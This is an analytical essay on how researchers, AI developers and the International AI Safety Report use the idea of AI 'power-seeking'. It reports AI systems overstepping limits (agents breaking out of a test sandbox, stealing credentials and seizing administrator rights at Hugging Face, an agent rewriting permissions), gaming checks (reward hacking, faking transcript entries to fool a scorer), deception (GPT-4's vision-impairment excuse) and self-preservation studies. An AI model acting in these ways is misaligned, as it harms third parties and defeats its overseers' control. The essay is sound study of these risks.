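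Huang and colleagues then multiplied the scores for motive, capability and evasion into a single loss-of-control score, which ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. To test whether this score predicts failures, they ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model did something harmful and a monitoring system missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its failure rate was 0.84.

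The correlation is high, but it is evidence for the combined score, and power-seeking makes up only a fifth of one of that score's three factors. The correlation would remain even if the power-seeking questions measured nothing useful. The test cases also give the model much of its motive. In one, the prompt casts the model as the supreme authority over the future of intelligence, and the setting presents safety constraints as reducing capability. A model that goes along with this is nearly following instructions, so the correlation may partly show that models that yield to one set of leading prompts also yield to another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the score in simulations, not on real losses of control, and that more realistic simulations are needed.

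### Grading the evidence

A month earlier, Uuk and colleagues had published the most systematic review so far. They use the phrase "loss of control from power-seeking AI" for cases in which a system resists human oversight and strategically seeks more autonomy without any human intending it. They rated 19 studies of eight properties that could make this possible. Three of the researchers independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

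Of the eight properties that Uuk and colleagues rate, the closest to power-seeking is self-preservation, which they treat as a special case of power-seeking because a system that has been shut down has no power. Their evidence comes from two studies. One put 16 models into crises where a harmful act was the only way to preserve their goal. The other found that Claude models behaved differently when they had been told that training would change their values, but the effect shrank substantially once the researchers removed the explicit information about that threat. On this basis Uuk and colleagues rate self-preservation "weakly plausible", and they calculate that a stricter rater would call it "speculative". Neither study tested whether a model acquires resources. The review therefore contains very little about whether any system seeks power, although it covers many abilities that would help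 a system do so.

Uuk and colleagues concentrated on capabilities partly by choice, because they found the research on propensities sparse. They rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible. They rated autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it disagreed. None of the studies scored well on realism. They had chosen studies partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention, so the overall evidence may be weaker still.

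The review rated only situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". That would be reassuring for anyone who relies on tests, because a model that cannot recognise a test cannot behave well only while being tested. But the review covers models released up to mid-2025, and its search for studies ended that August. The newer models that Huang and colleagues tested averaged 0.71 out of 1 on tasks such as spotting a monitoring program among other files. The tasks differ, so the results do not contradict each other, but the review's rating may already be out of date.

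Uuk and colleagues argue that weak findings do not undermine the theoretical case, because the behaviour might appear only in more capable systems. Hadshar offered a similar explanation in 2023, suggesting that models were not yet goal-directed enough to seek power. This may well be correct, but it makes the theoretical case hard to test, because finding power-seeking would support it while finding none would not refute it. The low rates that Azarm and colleagues found in 2026, in models far better at pursuing long tasks than those of 2023, are some evidence against it. That evidence is weak because each task ended after at most 25 turns, which they suspect is too short for instrumental convergence to appear.

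## How AI developers have used the term

OpenAI used "power-seeking" in a product document in March 2023, before researchers had run most of the experiments described above. The *GPT-4 System Card* sorts the model's risks into twelve areas, including hallucination, privacy and economic effects. Section 2.9 covers one of these areas, "Potential for Risky Emergent Behaviors", in about a page and a half and uses the term eight times. OpenAI had consulted more than 50 outside experts, including some alignment researchers. It conceded that the way it found them probably favoured risks already prominent among academics and AI companies.

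### Section 2.9 and its references

OpenAI begins by listing capabilities that might emerge in more powerful models and that it finds particularly concerning. The first is making and acting on long-term plans, for which it cites *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, whose first author, Richard Ngo, worked at OpenAI. The second is the ability "to accrue power and resources", which it calls power-seeking, citing Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The third is increasingly "agentic" behaviour, such as pursuing goals that nobody spelled out, for which it cites *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* by Alan Chan and colleagues (2023). OpenAI adds that it does not intend "agentic" to humanise language models, but it does not include a similar caveat for "power-seeking", where one is at least as necessary.

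As evidence that such behaviour already exists, OpenAI cites Chan and colleagues again, along with Jacob Andreas's *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) and Jacob Steinhardt's essay *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023).

OpenAI first uses "power-seeking" for a capability, something a model might be able to do. Three sentences later, it uses the term for a feature of good plans. It writes that for most possible objectives the best plans involve power-seeking, because power helps to achieve the objectives and to protect them from change, and it cites Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper. A footnote explains that a system will fail if it doesn't survive long enough or can't get the minimum resources its goal requires. This gives the system a reason to get enough resources, but a much weaker reason to keep accumulating them, which is the behavior that worries people.

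OpenAI then writes that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents", citing the theorem by Turner and colleagues, the sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, and the paper by Krakovna and Kramar from the same month as the card. OpenAI states the claim without a "may" and does not attribute it to researchers.

| OpenAI's words | Work behind them | Conditions left out |
|---|---|---|
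| "power-seeking" | All three | The proofs concern keeping options open and staying alive. That agents would accumulate resources at others' expense was only a conjecture. |
| "optimal for most reward functions" | Turner and colleagues | The environment is finite and fully observable and has the right symmetry. "Most" can mean half, and it counts ways of assigning rewards, not goals that developers choose. |
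| "many types of agents" | Turner and Tadepalli | The agent's way of deciding must be retargetable. It need not be optimal at all. |
| "many types of agents" | Krakovna and Kramar | The agent has learned a goal, drawn at random from those its training allows, and is in a situation from which it can reach nothing familiar. |

The sentence also combines two results to claim that power-seeking is *optimal for many types of agents*, which neither result established. Turner and colleagues proved a result about optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli could cover many types of agents only because they dropped the assumption of optimality.

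Turner and Tadepalli give the main conditions in their abstract. They state the earlier result for fully observable environments, and immediately warn that the real world isn't fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. OpenAI's system card includes the phrase "most reward functions" but omits this warning.

In the same sentence, OpenAI goes on to say there is evidence that existing models "can identify power-seeking as an instrumentally useful strategy", and cites reference 29. That is *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* by Ethan Perez and colleagues (February 2022), which is about using one language model to attack another and which OpenAI also cites on that subject. Perez was first author of the December 2022 paper, described above, in which language models wrote test questions for language models. That paper is reference 19 in the card,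 where OpenAI cites it for sycophancy. OpenAI may have given the wrong number for the citation that comes closest to evidence of power-seeking in language models. The December paper, which it probably meant, would support only a claim about the answers that models give.

OpenAI ends the passage with its reason for testing, "the high risks it could present", and cites Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and Carlsmith's report. It gives neither Carlsmith's estimate nor his premises. The word "could" applies to the risks, so OpenAI presents the danger as uncertain but the theory as settled.

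### What the Alignment Research Center tested

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, early access to several versions of GPT-4 to assess risks from power-seeking. According to OpenAI, the "specific form" of power-seeking that ARC assessed was the ability to replicate autonomously and acquire resources. ARC's evaluation team later became a separate organisation, METR.

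ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether such a program, running on a rented cloud computer with a small amount of money and an account with a language-model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become more robust. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding the program's traces on its current server. ARC also looked at whether the model could make sensible plans that took account of its own vulnerabilities, and whether it could hire people through TaskRabbit for small jobs.

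The model was ineffective at replicating, at acquiring resources and at avoiding shutdown "in the wild".

OpenAI illustrates the tests with the CAPTCHA episode. The worker asked the model whether it was a robot. The model, prompted to reason aloud, wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. OpenAI's bullet points leave out the help from a researcher that Summerfield and colleagues describe, so people who retell the story without that help are following the card. The model succeeded at this one small step but failed the test as a whole.

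Autonomous replication is reasonable to measure, because either a working copy exists on another computer or it doesn't. As a measure of power-seeking, though, it would miss a system that gained a great deal of influence inside a single company without copying itself. It would also count a model that copied itself because somebody had set it up to do so, which would demonstrate the ability ARC was asking about but not a tendency to seek power.

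This matters less than one might expect for a negative result. A model that cannot copy itself will not do so whatever its goals are, whereas a model that behaves well in a test might behave differently elsewhere. However, the result covers only the versions ARC had. ARC could not fine-tune the model (give it extra training for the task), which might have improved its performance. It also never had the version that OpenAI released. OpenAI acknowledged that this version handled longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and that both improvements were relevant to what had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version, with its own fine-tuning, before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

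The overview at the front of the card reflects these limits only in the word "probably". OpenAI concludes there that "the current model is probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself, but doesn't mention that the versions ARC tested differed from the one on sale.

In the overview, OpenAI also calls autonomous replication and resource gathering a risk that, "while speculative, may become possible with sufficiently advanced AI systems". About a dozen pages later, section 2.9 makes the statement about optimality without qualification. The two are compatible, since one can know what would be best for an agent without knowing whether any agent will be able to do it, but OpenAI never explains how they fit together. Someone who read only one of these sections could take away either a remote possibility or a mathematical result, depending on which one they read.

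Section 2.9 led to only one outside test, and it does not specify any result that would have delayed the release. At the end of the system card, OpenAI calls for better evaluations of risky emergent behaviours. Its examples are situational awareness, persuasion and long-horizon planning, and do not include power-seeking.

### What the safety frameworks measure

A rule for when to stop has to use something measurable, and power-seeking is hard to measure. The safety frameworks that developers began publishing in autumn 2023 set most of their thresholds for a model's abilities or for harm people might do with it. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025) focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. xAI's framework (August 2025) does cover loss of control, measured partly by how often a model gives dishonest answers.

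Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to the theory. Its February 2025 version introduced levels of "instrumental reasoning", which means reasoning about what would help to achieve a goal. A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that DeepMind could no longer rule out its undermining human control. The threshold depends on whether the model could get around basic oversight if it tried, so a model with entirely harmless goals could cross it. This threshold does not assume that most goals lead to power-seeking, and it is much easier to defend than a forecast of what a model will try.

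System cards have to describe how a model behaved as well as what it could do. *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*, a blog post about Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), quotes the company's overall judgement. Anthropic found "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions" but saw no major new risk, because the model lacked coherent misaligned tendencies, generally preferred to behave safely, and was poor at acting on its own on "misaligned drives that might rarely arise".

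*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicts that certain drives will appear in almost any capable agent that has a goal. Anthropic uses the same word for rare accidents, so the two disagree about how often to expect them. Unlike its other reasons, Anthropic's last reason is about models' ability, and it will stop being reassuring as models get better at long tasks, even if their tendencies stay the same.

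METR, the successor to ARC's evaluation team, had switched to a different expression by then. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 as an assessment of the risk of "catastrophic loss of control". METR used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose, though the review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions to help METR decide whether the measurements could be misleading. OpenAI's account of the 2023 test includes no check of this kind, although a model's failure to copy itself is evidence about its ability only if it was trying.

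| Document | Expression | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | Power-seeking | An ability to accrue power and resources, and also a feature of the best plans |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, September 2023 | Autonomous replication | An ability; early signs of it call for stricter safeguards |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Model autonomy | An ability that a model would need in order to escape its developer's servers or acquire resources |
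| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, February 2025 | Instrumental reasoning | An ability to get round oversight |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 card, May 2025 | Misaligned tendencies and drives | A propensity, which Anthropic weighed together with ability |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5, August 2025 | Catastrophic loss of control | An outcome, whatever its cause |

A power-seeking system would need autonomy and replication and might cause loss of control, but none of these terms is a synonym for power-seeking.

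### Amodei's objection to inevitability

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The essay also directly discusses what Amodei calls "misaligned power-seeking", a phrase he uses for a particular argument about training.

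The argument is that developers train a model on many different tasks, such as writing software or designing drugs, and that gaining power and resources helps with nearly all of them. The model therefore learns either to seek power for its own sake or to reason about each new task in a way that leads it to seek power. It then carries this tendency into the world, where people are an obstacle to gaining power. This argument differs somewhat from the theorem of Turner and colleagues, who count reward functions and do not describe any training. According to the argument, the tendency develops during training, so one could in principle look for it as it forms.

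Amodei thinks something like this could happen but isn't inevitable. In his view, people who call it inevitable have mistaken a loose argument about incentives for a proof. He mainly objects that they imagine a model pursuing one narrow goal by cold calculation. He thinks the models Anthropic studies are much stranger than that, because they pick up a wide range of human-like characters and motives from their training text.

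This weakens some versions of the case more than others. A theorem about agents that maximise a reward function has little relevance if models don't work that way, but Carlsmith's argument doesn't rest on that assumption. A model with a jumble of human-like motives can still make plans, and many people with jumbled motives have wanted power.

Amodei suggests that a model might come to seek power without calculation, as part of a character it had absorbed, for example from stories about machines that rebel. He also describes dangerous behaviour that he would not call power-seeking, such as the AI equivalent of paranoia. His position is therefore less reassuring than a simple denial that power-seeking is inevitable, because it replaces one predictable failure with a larger number of unpredictable ones.

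He also runs a company that sells these models, so he has an interest in the view that they are not bound to turn on their users. But he does not argue for less caution, and whether the observation about human-like motives is correct depends on Anthropic's research, regardless of who makes it.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One would expect the idea of power-seeking to apply to this incident if it applies to anything in practice.

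OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent worked on an isolated computer and was supposed to capture a "flag", a piece of data that would prove it had broken in. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents instead exploited a flaw in Artifactory, the internal service from which they downloaded software packages, and reached the internet. They collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset and shared them on an improvised message board. Between 10 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of computers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this the first known case of an "automated agent collective" attacking without authorisation.

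This was power-seeking by the definition Azarm and colleagues used in their test. The agents acquired resources and evaded oversight on a far larger scale than had been seen in any experiment.

OpenAI attributes the break-ins to reward hacking, which it defines as finding an unintended way to an outcome that earns reward, without doing the task that the test was meant to measure. By its account, the agents were trying to cheat at ExploitGym, and the break-ins were a "byproduct" of their attempts to solve it. The report also refers to "misaligned behavior", and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), posted the same day, describes actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". This is a modest sense of misalignment, which concerns whether the agents did as they were instructed and makes no claim about what they would do with the world.

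Independent investigators described much the same events in plainer words. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), refers to "cheating", an "unsanctioned" message board and "misaligned behavior". It counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack. In a summary with the same title, the Redwood investigator, Greenblatt (2026), describes a "universal cheat" that the agents found within four hours and their days of effort to "trick the scorer" into accepting it.

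The accounts differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions online. METR found that they already had the answers, because within hours they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. The agents' written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any flag they had not captured in the intended way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check. According to METR, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this supposed scorer worked.

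"Reward hacking" and "power-seeking" are compatible explanations of the agents' behavior. The first refers to their goal, a passing score, while the second would describe how they pursued it, by collecting credentials, administrator rights and helpers because these would be useful for getting the score. OpenAI's report meets the test used here for the idea of power-seeking, as distinct from the term, because it describes agents gaining access "in pursuit of their goal of solving the evaluation tasks".

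During training, an OpenAI agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had administrator privileges, used them to rewrite the computer's permissions settings and give itself full access, and changed the time. OpenAI classifies this as "reaching for unintended tools". In the experiment by Azarm and colleagues, rewriting the permissions file to gain unrestricted access was the textbook example of power-seeking. Their model could have finished its task without the extra access, while OpenAI's agent apparently could not. Even so, a researcher counting cases of power-seeking would get a different total depending on whose terms he used.

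The agent also received a reward for this probing. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. This resembles the process Amodei describes, in which a model learns across many tasks that more access helps. Amodei never disputed that such a process could begin, and the finding doesn't show that it must lead to an attempt to take over.

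Other findings fit a narrower reading, in which the agents took whatever would help them get a passing score on tasks they couldn't solve. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also reports that a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure can fall by more than a factor of 100 when it works with the instructions and software that customers get. Such a large drop would be surprising if the agents wanted power in all circumstances. It is consistent with instrumental power-seeking, which is supposed to depend on circumstances. For example, an agent with an easy task has no use for stolen passwords.

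The evidence on self-preservation is clearer. METR describes agents that ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances in order to get information for the others. Some recruited volunteers by pressing agents that had little of their budget left, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent protects itself because it can't achieve its goal once it has stopped running. OpenAI uses "persistence" to mean that the models rarely gave up on a task, rather than self-preservation.

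At least 20 percent of the agents in METR's dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked entries, all on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the stated purpose was always to fool the automated scorer, never a human. OpenAI likewise found little sign of attempts to thwart human reviewers. Carlsmith's argument is about systems that work against the people trying to stop them, but on this evidence the agents hardly considered people at all.

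The report's wording calls for some caution because METR states that it edited the report for emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information. The investigators add that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting scrutiny influenced some of their decisions, but that they stand by their conclusions. The report contains no indication that anyone argued over the term "power-seeking". The agreed scope excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the question the forecasts depend on.

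OpenAI's remedies include new monitors that look for signs of misalignment such as deception, cheating, reward hacking, data theft, getting round safeguards, sabotage and destructive behaviour. Power-seeking is not among the examples. OpenAI is also drawing up triggers for escalation, such as an attempt to cross a security boundary or unauthorised coordination between agents. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, whether or not they know why the agent acted as it did.

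## The International AI Safety Report and other scientific assessments

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) was the interim version of what became the International AI Safety Report. It was written by a group of scientists advised by the nominees of 30 governments and came out in May 2024. It cites the same three papers that OpenAI's GPT-4 system card had cited in March 2023 for the claim that power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions, but it does so much more cautiously. Full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Each edition has a section on loss of control, and the wording of the concern changes between editions.

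### Who writes the report

The report grew out of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it, and the British government runs the secretariat with Mila, the AI institute in Quebec where Bengio works. A writing group drafts the text. Each participating government nominates one person to an Expert Advisory Panel, and the nominees include officials and academics. For the first two editions, the American nominee came from the Department of Commerce and the Chinese one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The panel for *International AI Safety Report 2026* had nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN, but none from the United States.

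Panel members comment on drafts, as do senior advisers, AI companies and civil society groups. The writers decide which comments to act on and have full discretion over the content. According to the front matter of the 2026 report, the panel gave "technical feedback only", so a government with a nominee on the panel has not adopted the report's wording. The interim report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government. Citing it as a warning from thirty governments that AI may seek power is therefore inaccurate.

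Some contributors also wrote some of the literature under review. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead for the first two editions, co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which both editions cite. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser throughout, wrote *Human Compatible*. The contributors also include sceptics such as Arvind Narayanan, another senior adviser throughout, and Sayash Kapoor, who joined the writing group in 2025. They wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book about what AI cannot do. Rose Hadshar, whose 2023 review found the evidence for power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive", joined the writing group for 2026. The report's citations are therefore not fully independent of its contributors, though it would be hard to staff such a report with experts who had never published on the subject.

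### May 2024: agents that could "seek power"

The interim report defined loss of control as a future in which society "can no longer meaningfully constrain" some advanced AI agents, even once they are clearly causing harm. It also described mathematical research on idealised agents that pursue goals, but warned that it is unclear how well the findings will apply to real systems. According to the report, if such agents can plan well enough, many of them would hinder people who tried to interfere. Many "could have a tendency to 'seek power'" by accumulating resources, interfering with oversight and avoiding being switched off, because doing so helps them achieve their goals.

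The passage contains both the idea and the word, in its verb form. "Idealised" restores a condition that OpenAI had left out, and "could have a tendency" is much weaker than "is optimal".

The claim about seeking power has six citations. Three are the ones in OpenAI's card: the theorem by Turner and colleagues, its sequel by Turner and Tadepalli, and the paper by Krakovna and Kramar on trained agents. The other three concern agents that interfere with the process that delivers their reward: *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, a 2021 paper on reward tampering by Everitt and colleagues, and *REALab* (2020) by Kumar and colleagues. The citations for the claim about resisting interference also include *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), which models a robot that a person may want to turn off.

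Their main reservation is that most of this research assumes a system "trained using a randomly chosen goal", whereas developers can substantially influence a system's goals. They apply this objection to all six works, but it does not fit them all. Turner and colleagues do average over randomly drawn reward functions, but their theorem involves no training. Krakovna and Kramar draw goals at random only from those compatible with the system's training. The objection fits the work on tampering least, because an agent's reason to tamper comes from how it receives its reward and does not depend on its goal being chosen at random.

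The report also raises a philosophical objection, citing Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental divergence* (2024), which had been published only months earlier. On this view, even an agent with a random goal would not necessarily show all the behaviours on the list. This objection goes deeper than the point about developers because it questions whether the conclusion follows once the assumption is granted.

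But they also report that one mathematical finding and some early experiments support the idea that such behaviour might occur in more realistic circumstances, "although weakly as of this writing". The mathematical finding is evidently that of Krakovna and Kramar, so the same paragraph cites their paper both as an example of the unrealistic assumption and as evidence from a more realistic setting. Both descriptions are fair, but a policy reader could not tell why from the numbered citations.

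The International AI Safety Report also distinguishes loss of control from catastrophe. The report notes that computer viruses have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. This is a useful reply to anyone who treats the two as the same, although a virus, like the nuclear contamination in Carlsmith's example, doesn't resist cleanup.

### January 2025: "control-undermining"

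The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* opens its section on loss of control with a box of eight definitions, none of which is for power-seeking. The section's main term is "control-undermining capabilities", meaning capabilities that would enable an AI system to undermine human control if it used them.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report lists ten capabilities that could help an AI system undermine human control, including deception, persuasion, situational awareness, autonomous replication and offensive hacking. Another is "scheming", defined as identifying ways to achieve goals that involve evading oversight. The list draws on sources including OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and a paper by what is now METR, so the terms developers used in 2023 passed fairly directly into an assessment for governments. The list does not include power-seeking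 or acquiring resources. The report avoids the double meaning that "power-seeking" had in OpenAI's system card by separating the question of whether future systems will be able to undermine control from the question of whether they would do so.

The International AI Safety Report uses "power-seeking" when discussing whether AI systems would undermine human control. It says some researchers believe that mathematical models support this concern. According to these models, most of the ways in which a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system could generalise from its training would lead to "control-undermining or otherwise 'power-seeking' behaviour". The word "otherwise" implies that undermining control is one kind of power-seeking.

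The quotation marks are weak evidence that the writers were distancing themselves from the word, because they also put them around "passive", "misaligned" and "goal misspecification", terms they use without reservation. The lack of a definition is better evidence that the word mattered little to them.

They cite Krakovna and Kramar for the main claim, and four other papers for "closely related results": the two by Turner and his co-authors, the one by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Unlike the main claim, however, the theorem by Turner and colleagues is not about generalising from training, a difference the phrase obscures. Carlsmith's six-premise report does not appear in the passage, and they cite his later *Scheming AIs* (2023) only as work on how systems generalise.

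The informal explanation also changed. In 2024 the examples began with accumulating resources. The 2025 International AI Safety Report instead explains that most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer who might interfere, which gives the system a reason to evade that overseer. It cites Russell's example of a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". This gives the system a good reason to avoid being switched off, but a much weaker reason to accumulate resources. The new emphasis is closer to what the proofs support, since the accumulation of resources was only a conjecture.

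"Control-undermining" is a milder term than "power-seeking", but it also has a different meaning. The report includes the case of a person who deliberately tells a system to resist interference and ignore later orders, and it quotes an AI pioneer who thinks "we should not resist succession" by machines. A system that followed such an order would undermine control without having worked out for itself that doing so was useful. A system that quietly bought computing power it didn't need, with nobody trying to stop it, would be seeking power but not yet undermining anyone's control.

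### The case against the models in 2025

The International AI Safety Report states that the mathematical results "do not directly imply" that control-undermining behaviour is likely in practice. An important limitation, according to the report, is that some key models "wrongly assume, for the sake of simplicity," that all possible ways of generalising from training are equally likely.

The 2025 objection is better than the one from 2024 because it addresses what the system learns. A believer in the theorems could accept the 2024 point, that developers choose goals carefully, and reply that the system may learn something else. In CoinRun, for example, "get the coin" and "go to the end unless the sky is green" both fit the agent's training. Counting compatible goals gives them equal weight, but hardly anyone would expect training to produce the rule about the sky as often. The writers conclude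 that researchers need to understand generalisation better before drawing strong conclusions about real systems.

They also have what they call a more fundamental worry. Many of the mathematical models rely on concepts such as an AI system's "goals", which researchers do not understand well and cannot observe directly in general-purpose AI. The worry also applies to Carlsmith's argument, which depends on systems having objectives, and to any prose version of the coffee example.

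The 2025 passage omits two reservations: Gallow's objection, which the interim report had included, and Krakovna and Kramar's most restrictive assumption, that the agent has reached a situation from which it cannot get back to anything it encountered in training. A reader of the passage would learn that the models give the possibilities the wrong weights, but not that the main model applies only in such situations.

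The report concludes from the models that if training gives a sufficiently capable system the wrong goals, those goals will disproportionately lead it to undermine control. It treats the likelihood of wrong goals as a separate question, on which the evidence is mixed. More capable systems are sometimes better at exploiting mistakes in feedback. In one study, people judged a model's summaries under time pressure, and the model learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, with invented quotations that the raters believed. But training on human feedback has greatly reduced some unwanted behaviour, such as offensive output, and systems usually generalise better when they learn from a wider range of examples.

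An AI system that can tell when it is being watched could also behave well only at those times. The report compares this to a dog that has learned to stay off the sofa only while its owner is at home. It adds that the available evidence gives little indication of how likely this is in AI systems.

For direct evidence they cite three studies of language models: Perez and colleagues' questionnaires, the MACHIAVELLI games, and *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), on models that tamper with their reward. They describe these as early work that might validate the mathematical models or cast doubt on them, but do not claim that it has done either.

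### February 2026: capability, propensity and environment

The International AI Safety Report 2026 organises its discussion of loss of control around what a system can do, what it tends to do, and where people deploy it. It describes the question of propensity almost as the 2025 report did, as whether future systems will "leverage their capabilities to undermine control". Neither "power-seeking" nor the mathematical models appear under that heading, though the term may appear elsewhere in the report.

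The report still includes an example of instrumental reasoning. It says misalignment could lead a system to resist shutdown "in order to continue pursuing a misaligned goal". This counts under the test used throughout this reference because the system would seek survival as a means to another goal. But resisting shutdown is one example in a list, after giving false information and concealing undesirable actions, and the report does not claim instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals would lead a system to behave this way.

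This leaves unexplained why a more capable system with a wrong goal would work against people instead of just performing badly. A box in the section describes how a system might acquire the wrong goal, but its example, the coin-collecting agent, only ran to the wrong place and didn't resist anyone who tried to move it. In 2025 the mathematical models and the coffee example gave an explanation, though an imperfect one. The 2026 passage has little beyond the phrase about resisting shutdown.

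The paper describes three features of a deployment that affect the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what resources and channels the AI system can access, and what it has permission to do. A customer service chatbot cannot create new computing resources or steal a model's weights, but a system with access to cloud infrastructure might. Access and permissions are much of what a power-seeking system would want. The paper treats them as things people grant, so a government can consider rules about them without first deciding whether AI systems seek power. The paper also warns that competition may push companies to grant too much access and permission.

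A weakness of this approach is that the permissions a system starts with limit the risk only if it cannot acquire others. Within five months, in July 2026, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face gained administrator rights that nobody had given them.

*The Loss of Control Playbook*, published in November 2025, had already used similar vocabulary. It also deals with deployment contexts and recommends forgoing some high-stakes deployments. It defines propensities more strictly, as behaviour that a system tends to display under real-world conditions, with real prompts and safety mechanisms. By that definition, most experiments on power-seeking in language models do not measure propensities, because they place the model in invented scenarios.

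The 2026 report cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's GPT-4o did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power and less consistently on other steps towards replicating themselves. In a separate laboratory study, a model copied what it had been told were its own code and weights to new servers when it had the chance. The report concludes that current systems fell well short of what loss of control would require, partly because agents lost track of long tasks and could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. The point about obstacles looks dated after July's events, in which agents spent days working around obstacles on another company's machines. Those events are weaker evidence about persistence, which the report defines as continuing to operate despite attempts at shutdown, because several of the agents willingly ended their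 own runs.

The report makes no policy recommendations, so no threshold or duty in any edition depends on these passages. The 2026 edition lists as an evidence gap how likely a model must be to undermine control before mandatory mitigation is justified. *The Loss of Control Playbook* shows that developers differ widely on a related threshold. Anthropic's first threshold for automated AI research is met when a model can replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, while Google DeepMind's is met when a model has substantially accelerated AI development.

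### What changed, and the reasons given

The table compares the passages in which the writers discuss whether AI systems would work against human control.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Agents could tend to "seek power" | "Control-undermining or otherwise 'power-seeking' behaviour" | A propensity to use capabilities against human intentions |
| Examples | Accumulating resources, interfering with oversight, avoiding deactivation | Evading an overseer, making shutdown difficult | Resisting shutdown to go on pursuing a misaligned goal |
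| Support | Mathematical models and weak early experiments | Mathematical models, with experiments only beginning | Misaligned behaviour in existing systems |
| Main reservation | Developers influence goals, so they are not random | Ways of generalising are not equally likely, and nobody can observe "goals" directly | Evidence is too thin to tell how today's propensities would scale |

Bengio's forewords give general reasons for revising the report. In 2025 he wrote that the contributors had tried to make every section more rigorous and the whole report more relevant to policymakers. In 2026 he wrote that they had added forecasts and scenarios and narrowed the scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. These reasons do not explain why "control-undermining" replaced "seek power", or why the mathematics is missing from the 2026 passage on propensity. The 2025 report comes closest to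 commenting on vocabulary when it notes that the field has no standardised terminology for loss-of-control scenarios.

The sequence may reflect a retreat from the theory, but it could equally reflect a new set of writers, a shorter section or a wish for plainer language. Unfamiliarity with the theory is the least likely explanation, since Hadshar was in the writing group, but the list of contributors does not show who drafted which section.

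### How the editions present disagreement

The first two editions sort expert opinion on loss of control into three camps. In both, some experts consider it implausible and some consider it likely. In the interim report, the third camp sees "low-likelihood risks" that deserve attention because they would be severe, but in the 2025 report it sees a "modest-likelihood risk". The 2025 report does not explain the change, and neither edition's sentence on the camps indicates how many experts belong to each.

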